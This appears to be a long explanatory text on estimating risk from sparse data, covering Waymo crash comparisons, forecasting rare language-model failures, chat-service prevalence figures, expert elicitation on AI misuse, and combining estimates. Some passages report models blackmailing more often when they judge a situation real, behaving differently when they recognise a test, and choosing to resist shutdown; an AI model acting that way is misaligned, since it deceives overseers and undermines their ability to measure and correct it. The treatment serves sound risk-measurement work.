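Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, have now driven enough miles for their crash rates to be compared with those of human drivers, at least for the more common kinds of crash. The newest full comparison in a peer-reviewed journal is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat and sorts crashes into eleven types. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and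 official mileage figures.

The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes were also significantly rarer. In an earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles, Kusano's team found 80 per cent fewer vehicles in crashes with any reported injury and 55 per cent fewer in police-reported crashes.

The hardest part of matching the two sides is that companies and people report different things. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers fail to report around half of all crashes to the police, and about a third of those with injuries. To reduce this mismatch, Kusano and colleagues added an estimate of unreported human crashes. They also looked at crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag or cause serious injury, which people are more likely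 to report.

#### An independent check

Waymo has an obvious interest in the outcome, so it matters that an outside research body, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), has tried a different method. IIHS released its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It had been submitted to a journal but had not yet passed peer review. The researchers started with 977 incidents that companies had reported between 2021 and 2024, and removed those that were not on public roads, were not crashes or happened under manual control. After reading the descriptions of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in 22 per cent of them.

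Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. The rates are therefore:

Waymo: 64 / 50 ≈ 1.3 per million miles
Human drivers: 900,509 / 222,000 ≈ 4.1 per million miles

Waymo's rate is 68 per cent lower than the human rate. Accounting only for chance variation in the 64 crashes gives a range of roughly 60 to 76 per cent for the reduction. The human rate is about twice the national 2.1, partly because Teoh and colleagues count each vehicle in a crash, so a two-car collision counts twice. Comparing Waymo's 1.3 with the national 2.1 would mix the two ways of counting and give a reduction of only about 40 per cent.

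Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. But Collision Repair Mag reports that the researchers had data from only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers at the four-city average would be in about two crashes over that distance, so a single crash could move the Austin figure by more than 40 percentage points.

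#### Objections to the comparison

People may disagree about whether a reasonable person would have called the police, but borderline cases are unlikely to reverse the result. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on automated driving systems (ADS), Jang (2026) had a language model apply a written version of the same test. The model classed 26.8 per cent of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 per cent for IIHS on the same basis. If the extra crashes were spread evenly, Waymo's count would rise from 64 to about 79 and the reduction would shrink from 68 to about 61 per cent. Waymo would have needed about 200 reportable crashes to match the human rate.

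Measures of severity are easier to get wrong. Many studies count a crash as serious if a vehicle is towed. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless company's car was towed and 159 in which the other party's was, although the company's car was usually stationary when the other car hit it. Companies tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Reversing collisions seemed to make up ten times their usual share of the more serious crashes when any tow counted, but there were none when only tows of the other party's car counted.

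Empty cars lower the injury figures because they have no passengers to hurt. About half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved a car with nobody inside. Injuries occurred in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes he compared and 66 per cent of the human ones. Among driverless cars with people in them, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. The lower number of injuries is real, but part of it has nothing to do with how well the car drives. Empty trips also add miles without carrying anyone. If half of Waymo's miles were empty (an invented figure), it would have 2.6 crashes per million miles driven with a passenger, and its advantage over human drivers by that measure would fall to less than 40 per cent.

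IIHS excluded motorways, which driverless Waymo cars did not use in those years, but could not match the time of day or the type of vehicle. If Waymo drives a larger share of its miles in cities late at night than the drivers it is compared with, and those miles are more dangerous, an unmatched benchmark makes its cars look less safe than they are. Waymo describes two further studies on time and location that the same journal has accepted (Awan, 2026, *Waymo research*).

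Insurance claims avoid the problem with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with newer cars with driver-assistance features. Police-reportable crashes and insurance claims both favour Waymo by a wide margin, and they are unlikely to share the same biases.

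These results don't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The company passed 200 million miles in February 2026. At the human fatality rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, that distance would result in about two deaths, too few for a comparison. The results also don't extend to other companies. In the IIHS data, Cruise had 50 reportable crashes, but it published too little mileage data to calculate a rate.

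### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale, because they may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. By the rule of three, a thousand answers without a failure support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, which could still mean millions of failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query and use it to predict how the model will behave across many more queries.

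A language model picks its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Testing each query once would probably miss this. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many answers to the same query or, with less computation, calculate the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer.

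Next, they convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and outliers. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one called Gumbel, in which this relationship is approximately linear. To forecast the worst query among *n*, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n:

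ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

They then convert the score back into a probability. The figures below are invented and use two points on the line instead of ten.

| Position of the query | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.0001 (10⁻⁴) | Test |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 (10⁻³) | Test |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 (10⁻²·²⁵) | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 (10⁻¹·⁶⁹) | Forecast |

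The size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries. If the testers had taken one answer per query, they would probably have seen no failures in 1,000 queries. The worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts.

The last step is to combine the queries. If each of *n* queries receives one answer, and pᵢ is the probability that the answer to query *i* is a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can be high even when every pᵢ is low.

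#### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all aimed at extracting instructions. They forecast from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against sets of up to 90,000. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of concentrating on the extremes.

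| Measure of accuracy | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error for the worst query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error for the chance of any failure (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

The factors come from average errors on a logarithmic scale. Of the worst-query forecasts, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad misses must account for much of the average error, which corresponds to a factor of 50. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a behaviour that will appear in the first week from one that may never appear, but they are too rough to go into a risk model as single numbers. An analyst should instead enter a range that extends at least a factor of ten in each direction.

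Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they reassure a developer who should be worried. The extreme-value method makes fewer of them, but a third of its forecasts are still too low, which is a lot.

In an experiment on one small model, the errors were smaller when the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would produce the behaviour more than half the time. Results were also better for harmful choices, such as resisting a shutdown, by a model given ordinary jobs, although this evidence came from multiple-choice questions, and a model may choose differently when it acts.

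#### What the forecasts leave open

The deployments in these experiments were all simulated, and were at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues point out that billions of queries is only a little further on a logarithmic scale, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, so the experiments did not cover what happens when real users ask different things from the testers.

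In late 2025, OpenAI described a method that addresses part of this problem. It takes past conversations with users, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a new one, so the test inputs are messages people really sent. The method covers only what people asked of earlier models. It also works less well for agents, because a recorded conversation cannot show how websites or other people would have reacted to a different action.

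The formula for combining queries assumes that answers are independent, but in the AISI runs, files and accounts left behind by one agent changed what later agents did. When failures can spread like this, the first one makes others more likely, so a forecast based on isolated queries will underestimate the number of failures.

### What chat services can count

Companies that run chat services can measure how often something occurs among real users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 per cent is about 1.2 million people a week.

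The 0.15 per cent figure is a prevalence, the share of a group in a certain state during a certain period. It doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been suicidal anyway, and some may have turned to the chatbot because they were already in distress. The conversation may have helped some, harmed others and made no difference to the rest, but the figure includes them all equally. To estimate marginal risk, a researcher would need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot. A trial comparing two ways of responding, or a study following similar users and non-users over time, could measure part of that.

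A weekly figure also can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly one, because the same person may appear in many weeks. The yearly total would be only slightly higher than 1.2 million if most of them were the same people each week, but tens of millions if most were new.

Counting rare conversations is difficult, and OpenAI warned that its figures could change as its methods improved. When a condition is rare, most of the people a detector could misclassify don't have it, so even a low rate of false positives can inflate the count. Suppose that 1,500 people in a million really show the signs, and an automatic detector finds 90 per cent of them (1,350) but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else (about 1,000). The company would then report about 2,350 people, over 50 per cent too many, even though its detector is right about nearly everybody.

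Prevalence is still a useful measure of exposure, because a failure rate that looks negligible could affect many people. If each of these 1.2 million people had one conversation a week, and one in 10,000 of those conversations contained a dangerous reply, there would be 120 conversations with dangerous replies a week.

### When a test rate does not carry over

The simplest reason for a rate to change is that people ask different questions. In the earlier example, 300 of the assistant's 500 dangerous answers concerned patients with failing kidneys. Suppose 60,000 of the million questions were about such patients. The assistant then gave dangerous answers to 1 in 200 of those questions and 1 in 4,700 of the rest. In a hospital group with a large kidney clinic, where 300,000 in a million questions are about such patients, the same assistant would give about 1,650 dangerous answers per million,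 more than three times as many.

An analyst can correct for this by measuring the rate for each kind of patient and weighting each rate by how common that kind is in the new setting. The correction works only for differences that someone recorded. The same reasoning applies to Jones and colleagues' queries. A model wrote them to extract dangerous instructions, so failure rates on them are far higher than they would be among people asking for recipes.

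Adversaries cause a more serious problem, because they choose their inputs and try again. If a safeguard fails in 1 per cent of attempts, an ordinary user will rarely see it happen, but someone who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This is the rule of three in reverse: if each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success. Attackers also learn from each refusal and share what works, so their success rate rises. A test with a fixed list of attacks therefore measures only how well the safeguard stops those attacks, and a figure for all attacks would soon be out of date.

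Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate was several times higher in runs where it stated that the situation was real, although that comparison was not randomised. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations that it takes to be real and never in those it identifies as tests. If it correctly identifies 90 per cent of the tests, the testers will observe a rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests narrows the interval but leaves it centred on 0.1 per cent. Conversely, a model can mistake real people for part of an exercise and treat them accordingly. AISI found mixed evidence about whether the agents in its incident understood that they were acting in the real world.

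The hospitals can avoid many of these problems by starting small and measuring failures in real use. They could introduce the assistant on a few wards and have a pharmacist check each of its first 6,000 answers before anyone acts on it. The questions would come from real patients, and the assistant would have few clues that it was being tested. Even if the pharmacist missed every error, a rate of 1 in 2,000 would mean about three dangerous answers and, with the fractions from the worked example, a 6 per cent chance of one serious harm. A small start offers much less protection when the first failure could be a disaster, or when people who mean harm will wait until the system is widely available.

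## Asking experts for numbers that no data supply

The hospitals can count dangerous answers on a few trial wards, but no data show how many criminal groups will use a not-yet-released AI model to help them attack small firms next year. A risk model of such attacks still needs an estimate of that number. Analysts fill these gaps by asking people with relevant knowledge, as nuclear engineers have done for decades. Casual questions produce poor answers, because "unlikely" means 1 per cent to one person and 30 per cent to another, so analysts use a structured method called expert elicitation.

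### From a question to a number

In the worked example, clinicians miss 1 in 10 of the assistant's dangerous answers. Suppose the hospitals have not yet introduced the assistant and have to estimate that share. They begin by choosing people with different knowledge of this step, such as a ward pharmacist, a junior doctor and a researcher who studies medical errors, because people who trained together would tend to make the same mistakes.

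The next step is to word the question so that it has only one meaning and the hospitals can later compare the estimates with what happened. "How likely are clinicians to overlook errors?" doesn't specify which errors or which clinicians. A better question is "Of every 100 dangerous answers that the assistant gives on these wards next year, how many will a clinician follow without noticing the error?"

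Each expert then gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the low and the high. Thinking about the extremes first makes people consider reasons on both sides before they settle on a best guess. Experts choose their own confidence level because people who have to give a 90 per cent range usually make it too narrow. Suppose the pharmacist gives a low of 5, a high of 20 and a best guess of 10, with 60 per cent confidence. To compare her range with a colleague's 90 per cent range, an analyst can multiply the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 2.5 to 25. This convention is rough, but without it the least confident expert could appear to have the narrowest range.

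Suppose the five best guesses are 5, 8, 10, 12 and 40. When the experts discuss their reasons, they learn that the one who said 40 had counted errors that the clinician notices after the first dose. She lowers her estimate to 14, and the colleague who said 5 raises theirs to 6. If she had instead said 40 because she knew that night staff rarely check doses, the others should have moved their estimates towards hers.

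The last step is to pool the estimates. The mean is now 10, which gives 10 serious harms a year. Before the discussion, the mean was 15, which gave 15 serious harms a year, while the median was 10. When experts disagree widely, the pooling method can affect the result as much as the estimates themselves.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's weights

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers over two or more rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative person to dominate. But experts may move towards the middle of the group's answers simply because they have seen the summary.

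The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi process whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group, and then make second private estimates, which the analyst combines mathematically. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording, encouraging critical thinking and sharing evidence, and that the group does not have to agree.

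Both methods usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on "seed" questions, whose answers are known to the analyst but not to the experts. For each question, an expert gives a low value with a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 5 per cent chance of being too low. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into the four resulting intervals in the proportions 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent. The table compares two invented experts on ten seed questions.

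| | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal share | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% | |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With *N* questions, observed shares sᵢ and ideal shares pᵢ, it is:

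C = P(χ² > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Ben's ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, when they should have missed it about once. Cooke multiplies calibration by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who always answers "between 0 and 100 per cent" is never wrong but is no help. Even if Ben scored twice as high as Ana for narrowness, she would still get more than 200 times his weight.

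Seed questions that resemble the real one are hard to find. The hospitals could use results from past audits of prescribing errors. For AI's effect on crime, there are few known answers and they soon go out of date. The laboratory trial of novices would have made a good seed question, since even its organisers greatly overestimated how many people would succeed. But one question is far too few to decide how much weight each expert should get, and an expert who predicts novices well may still misjudge ransomware gangs.

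### SaferAI's study of cyberattacks

The most detailed use of elicitation for AI misuse is the December 2025 study by Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which covers the nine attack scenarios described earlier. In each scenario, the yearly damage is the product of four factors:

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

To use invented figures, if 100 groups each made 50 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeeded and each success caused $200,000 of damage, victims would lose $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20 per cent, the total would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

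The researchers estimated the baseline mostly from reports by police, government agencies and security companies, many of them from before attackers used AI widely. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model. Murray and colleagues report in their methods paper that they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, to test whether he would notice. He objected to all three. This is reassuring about one reviewer, but smaller errors would be harder to catch.

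#### From benchmark scores to estimates

The researchers wanted estimates that would stay usable as developers released better models. They asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had full access to a hypothetical model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty more than 90% of the time. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Once experts have estimated each factor at five levels of difficulty, an analyst can use a new model's benchmark score to find the matching estimates without asking the experts again.

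For one scenario, the mapping required each expert to estimate ten factors at five levels, give reasons for all 50 sets of estimates, and revise them after an online workshop. "Superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, led the workshop and questioned the experts' reasoning. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who took part covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Those nine may have been unusually interested in AI risk, since they agreed to weeks of work on it.

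The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical model became more capable. This is perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. The researchers also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as people who know they are outliers arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty.

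#### Language models as stand-in experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The model analysed each benchmark task, made an initial estimate, checked its estimate for overconfidence and then gave its final numbers. A human expert looked through all the results for implausible values.

Both groups estimated the risk in the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 per cent. The difference in total risk was larger still, and the humans' estimated increase was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. This can happen because the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the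 damage per attack are each half as large, their product is an eighth as large, and if each is 70 per cent lower, the product is about 37 times smaller.

These figures measure how much the simulated and human experts disagreed, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts were more sceptical that a model able to solve Cybench's puzzles would be much help in a real attack. That is a reasonable opinion, and in an earlier comparison the simulated experts' estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. Other differences are harder to defend. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable model, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but the same language model played all five,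 so their opinions were not independent.

#### Why two of the nine estimates fell

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI of the time than without it. The estimates with AI were based on the best benchmark results up to October 2025, which were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. The increase was largest for phishing by hobbyists. The estimate fell in the other two scenarios, which were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large firms.

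Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. A small reduction in several factors becomes a larger one when the factors are multiplied. The rest comes from the method. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean depends on its lower limit *a*, its most likely value *m* and its upper limit *b*:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

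If the baseline for a ransom payment runs from $1 million to $21 million, with $2 million most likely, the mean is (1 + 8 + 21)/6 = $5 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If they thought AI would raise the most likely payment to $3 million but gave a range of $2 million to $4 million, the mean would be (2 + 12 + 4)/6 = $3 million. The estimated harm would fall by 40 per cent even though they expected the most likely payment to rise. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

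Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and they describe the language-model estimates as experimental. The baseline data are sparse because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks. They also assume that attackers get around all of an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't respond with AI. These assumptions probably make the estimates too high, while the simulated experts' caution may make them too low, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

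The researchers think comparisons between scenarios are more useful, for example to decide which defences to strengthen first, but these also need care. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people), so the largest increase, for phishing, is based on tests of a different skill. The problem with narrow ranges also affects some scenarios more than others. The pairs of scenarios designed to show whether AI helps attackers move up to larger targets were inconclusive. For ransomware, the number of attackers rose for small firms but hardly changed for large ones. For infrastructure, more attackers targeted large facilities, but successful attacks increased less there than at small ones.

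### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

SaferAI's experts estimated the parts of a pathway. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts directly about the final harm for 24 categories of risk. The researchers, from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round.

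Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further steps against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts.

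On average, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic harm under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
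| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so one participant may have imagined a licensing law and another a few voluntary audits. The fall from 16.6 to 7 per cent for competition therefore shows that experts believe something practical would help, but it doesn't show which measure they had in mind. Risks with higher starting figures also had more room to fall. Neither column is a forecast, because a forecast would also need the probability that governments and companies make such efforts.

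#### What counts as catastrophic

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or "global democratic collapse", among other things. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths over 100 times as costly as the financial threshold. Someone who gave cyberattacks a 20 per cent probability of catastrophe might have been thinking of an expensive crime wave or of mass death, and the average combines both interpretations. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture.

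The financial scale also has a gap. "Severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so no category covered a loss of $50 billion. The researchers had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because damage from some risks already exceeded that amount each year.

One participant asked whether "harm" meant total or marginal harm, and gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is a blood test that their insurance won't pay for, these patients might be no better off without the formula. If some participants estimated total harm and others marginal harm, the average of their estimates has no clear baseline.

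#### Categories that overlap

A model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so the same imagined disaster could be counted in both figures. Other categories are closer to causes than to harms. Competition between developers, for example, does damage mainly by leading them to release unsafe systems, and that damage could also be counted under another heading.

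Combining the figures as if they were separate risks would therefore be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent probability, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent, but if all 18 described the same event, the probability of that event would be 10 per cent. According to GlobeNewswire (2026), the participants did not estimate the overall probability, and the researchers warned against calculating one from their answers.

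In the same press release, co-author Neil Thompson says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. He is right about the size of the numbers, but an aviation engineer can calculate a failure rate partly from component tests and records, whereas the Delphi percentages are averages of personal degrees of belief. The study includes a warning not to treat them as real-world frequencies. The percentages are a good reason to investigate a risk, but a regulator could not use them to check whether a system meets a limit.

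### What agreement among experts shows

An average can hide disagreement. If eight experts give a catastrophe a 5 per cent probability and two give it 90 per cent, the average is 22 per cent, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that participants disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. They tested for consensus only on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it, and agreement on those questions was strongest about the extremes. The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth.

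Real agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks when experts share the same sources and assumptions. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* experts has an error with a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), averaging nine experts reduces the typical error to 75 per cent of one expert's, and averaging 272 reduces it only to 71 per cent. Adding experts mostly averages out their individual errors, but not the errors they all share. Delphi feedback can raise the correlation, because participants see one another's answers before they revise their own.

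The Delphi participants specialised in AI risk, 79 per cent of them lived in Europe or North America, and some had nominated themselves. They rated the risks they worked on, which they may take more seriously than other people do. Specialists like these often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by average severity, but eighth when all the participants instead chose their three greatest concerns from the full list. The ranking can therefore depend on how the question is asked and who answers it.

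The experts' written reasons can be more useful than their average estimate, because they show why the experts disagree. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one participant predicted that by 2030 the most advanced models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, which would let them sustain sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. Others replied that AI has no real goals and that any harm would come from human values built into it. Researchers can test the prediction about engineering tasks well before 2030. If it fails, participants who relied on it should lower their estimates, but those who doubt that AI can have goals would have no reason to change theirs.

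## Combining the estimates into one figure with its uncertainty

By now the analyst has an estimate for every step of the pathway, from tests, records or experts, and most of these estimates are ranges. Combining them takes little arithmetic. The main mistake is treating related steps as unrelated, which can change the answer more than a thousandfold.

### Steps in a row and alternative routes

When a harm requires every step to happen, its probability is a product:

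P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

The hospital calculation followed this rule.

When any one of several routes is enough to cause the harm, the analyst can combine their probabilities with the formula 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which Jones and colleagues used to combine queries.

If one criminal group has a 20 per cent chance of attacking the hospitals this year and another, acting independently, has a 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44 per cent. Adding the two chances would give 50 per cent, because it double-counts years in which both groups attack. Expected losses, however, can be added. If each group attacks at most once and every attack costs $1 million, the expected loss is $500,000, since a year with two attacks costs twice as much as a year with one.

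The second formula assumes that the groups act independently. If both instead depend on the same weakness in the hospitals' network, and the first group attacks only in years when the second does, the chance of at least one attack falls to 30 per cent, but the chance of two rises from 6 to 20 per cent. A shared cause therefore makes it less likely that at least one event happens and more likely that they all do.

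### What a common cause does to the product

For long pathways, the second effect can be very large. If five steps each succeed 10 per cent of the time and are independent, all five succeed in 0.1⁵ of cases, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a common cause is present 10 per cent of the time and raises each step's chance of success to 80 per cent. It might be a careless target, since a company that neglects one safeguard often neglects the others. When the cause is absent, each step succeeds 2.2 per cent of the time, so the average for each step is still 10 per cent (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 2.2). But the chance that all five succeed is now:

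0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.022⁵ ≈ 0.033

The chance of all five steps happening is 3.3 per cent, more than 3,000 times the first answer of 0.001 per cent. An analyst who measured each step separately, across all targets, would get 10 per cent every time and see no sign of the problem. The product rule still works if the analyst measures each step only in the cases that got past the earlier ones. The five figures would then be 10, 64, 79, 80 and 80 per cent, because a target that has failed once is probably one of the careless ones.

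#### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which quantities affect which others. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each quantity has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its causes' values. In a variant of the hospital example, 45 of the 500 dangerous answers come from wrong entries in the drug database, which the clinician and the pharmacist both use to check doses. The network for this variant has an arrow from the source of the error to whether the clinician misses it, and another from the source to whether the pharmacist misses it.

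| Source of the error | Dangerous answers a year | Clinician misses | Pharmacist misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong database entry | 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Anything else | 455 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Each of the two checks misses 50 of the 500 errors, or 10 per cent. An analyst who treated the checks as independent would expect 5 errors a year to get past both, causing one serious harm. The network gives 45 errors and 9 serious harms a year.

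An analyst can also use the same network to reason backwards from evidence to causes. The chance that a dangerous answer came from the database is 9 per cent before anybody checks it, and rises to 90 per cent (45 of 50) once the clinician has missed it. In the same way, the analyst can enter a new test result or incident and update the rest of the estimate.

Jackson and colleagues consider these the two main advantages of Bayesian networks for AI, and note that simpler methods of estimating cyber risk often treat variables as independent or only weakly related. The drawback is that someone has to supply many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates of even a few. Murray and colleagues partly avoid this problem by leaving out steps whose outcome would change which path an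 attacker takes next. That keeps their models manageable, but the remaining steps can still depend on a common cause.

### Drawing from the ranges

So far each input has been a single number. To calculate with ranges instead, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value from each input's range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose the hospitals are 90 per cent confident that each of their three central estimates is right to within a factor of two. The number of dangerous answers is then between 250 and 1,000 a year, the share that clinicians miss is between 5 and 20 per cent, and the share of missed errors that cause serious harm is between 10 and 40 per cent. Three draws might look like this:

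| Draw | Dangerous answers | Missed | Cause serious harm | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 | 12% | 17% | 8.6 |
| 2 | 760 | 9% | 31% | 21.2 |
| 3 | 310 | 7% | 22% | 4.8 |

After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results and discards the lowest 500 and the highest 500. If the inputs follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the remaining 90 per cent run from about 3 to 33 serious harms a year, with a median of 10. Multiplying the three low ends and the three high ends would give a range of 1.25 to 80, which is too wide because the three inputs are rarely all at the same extreme.

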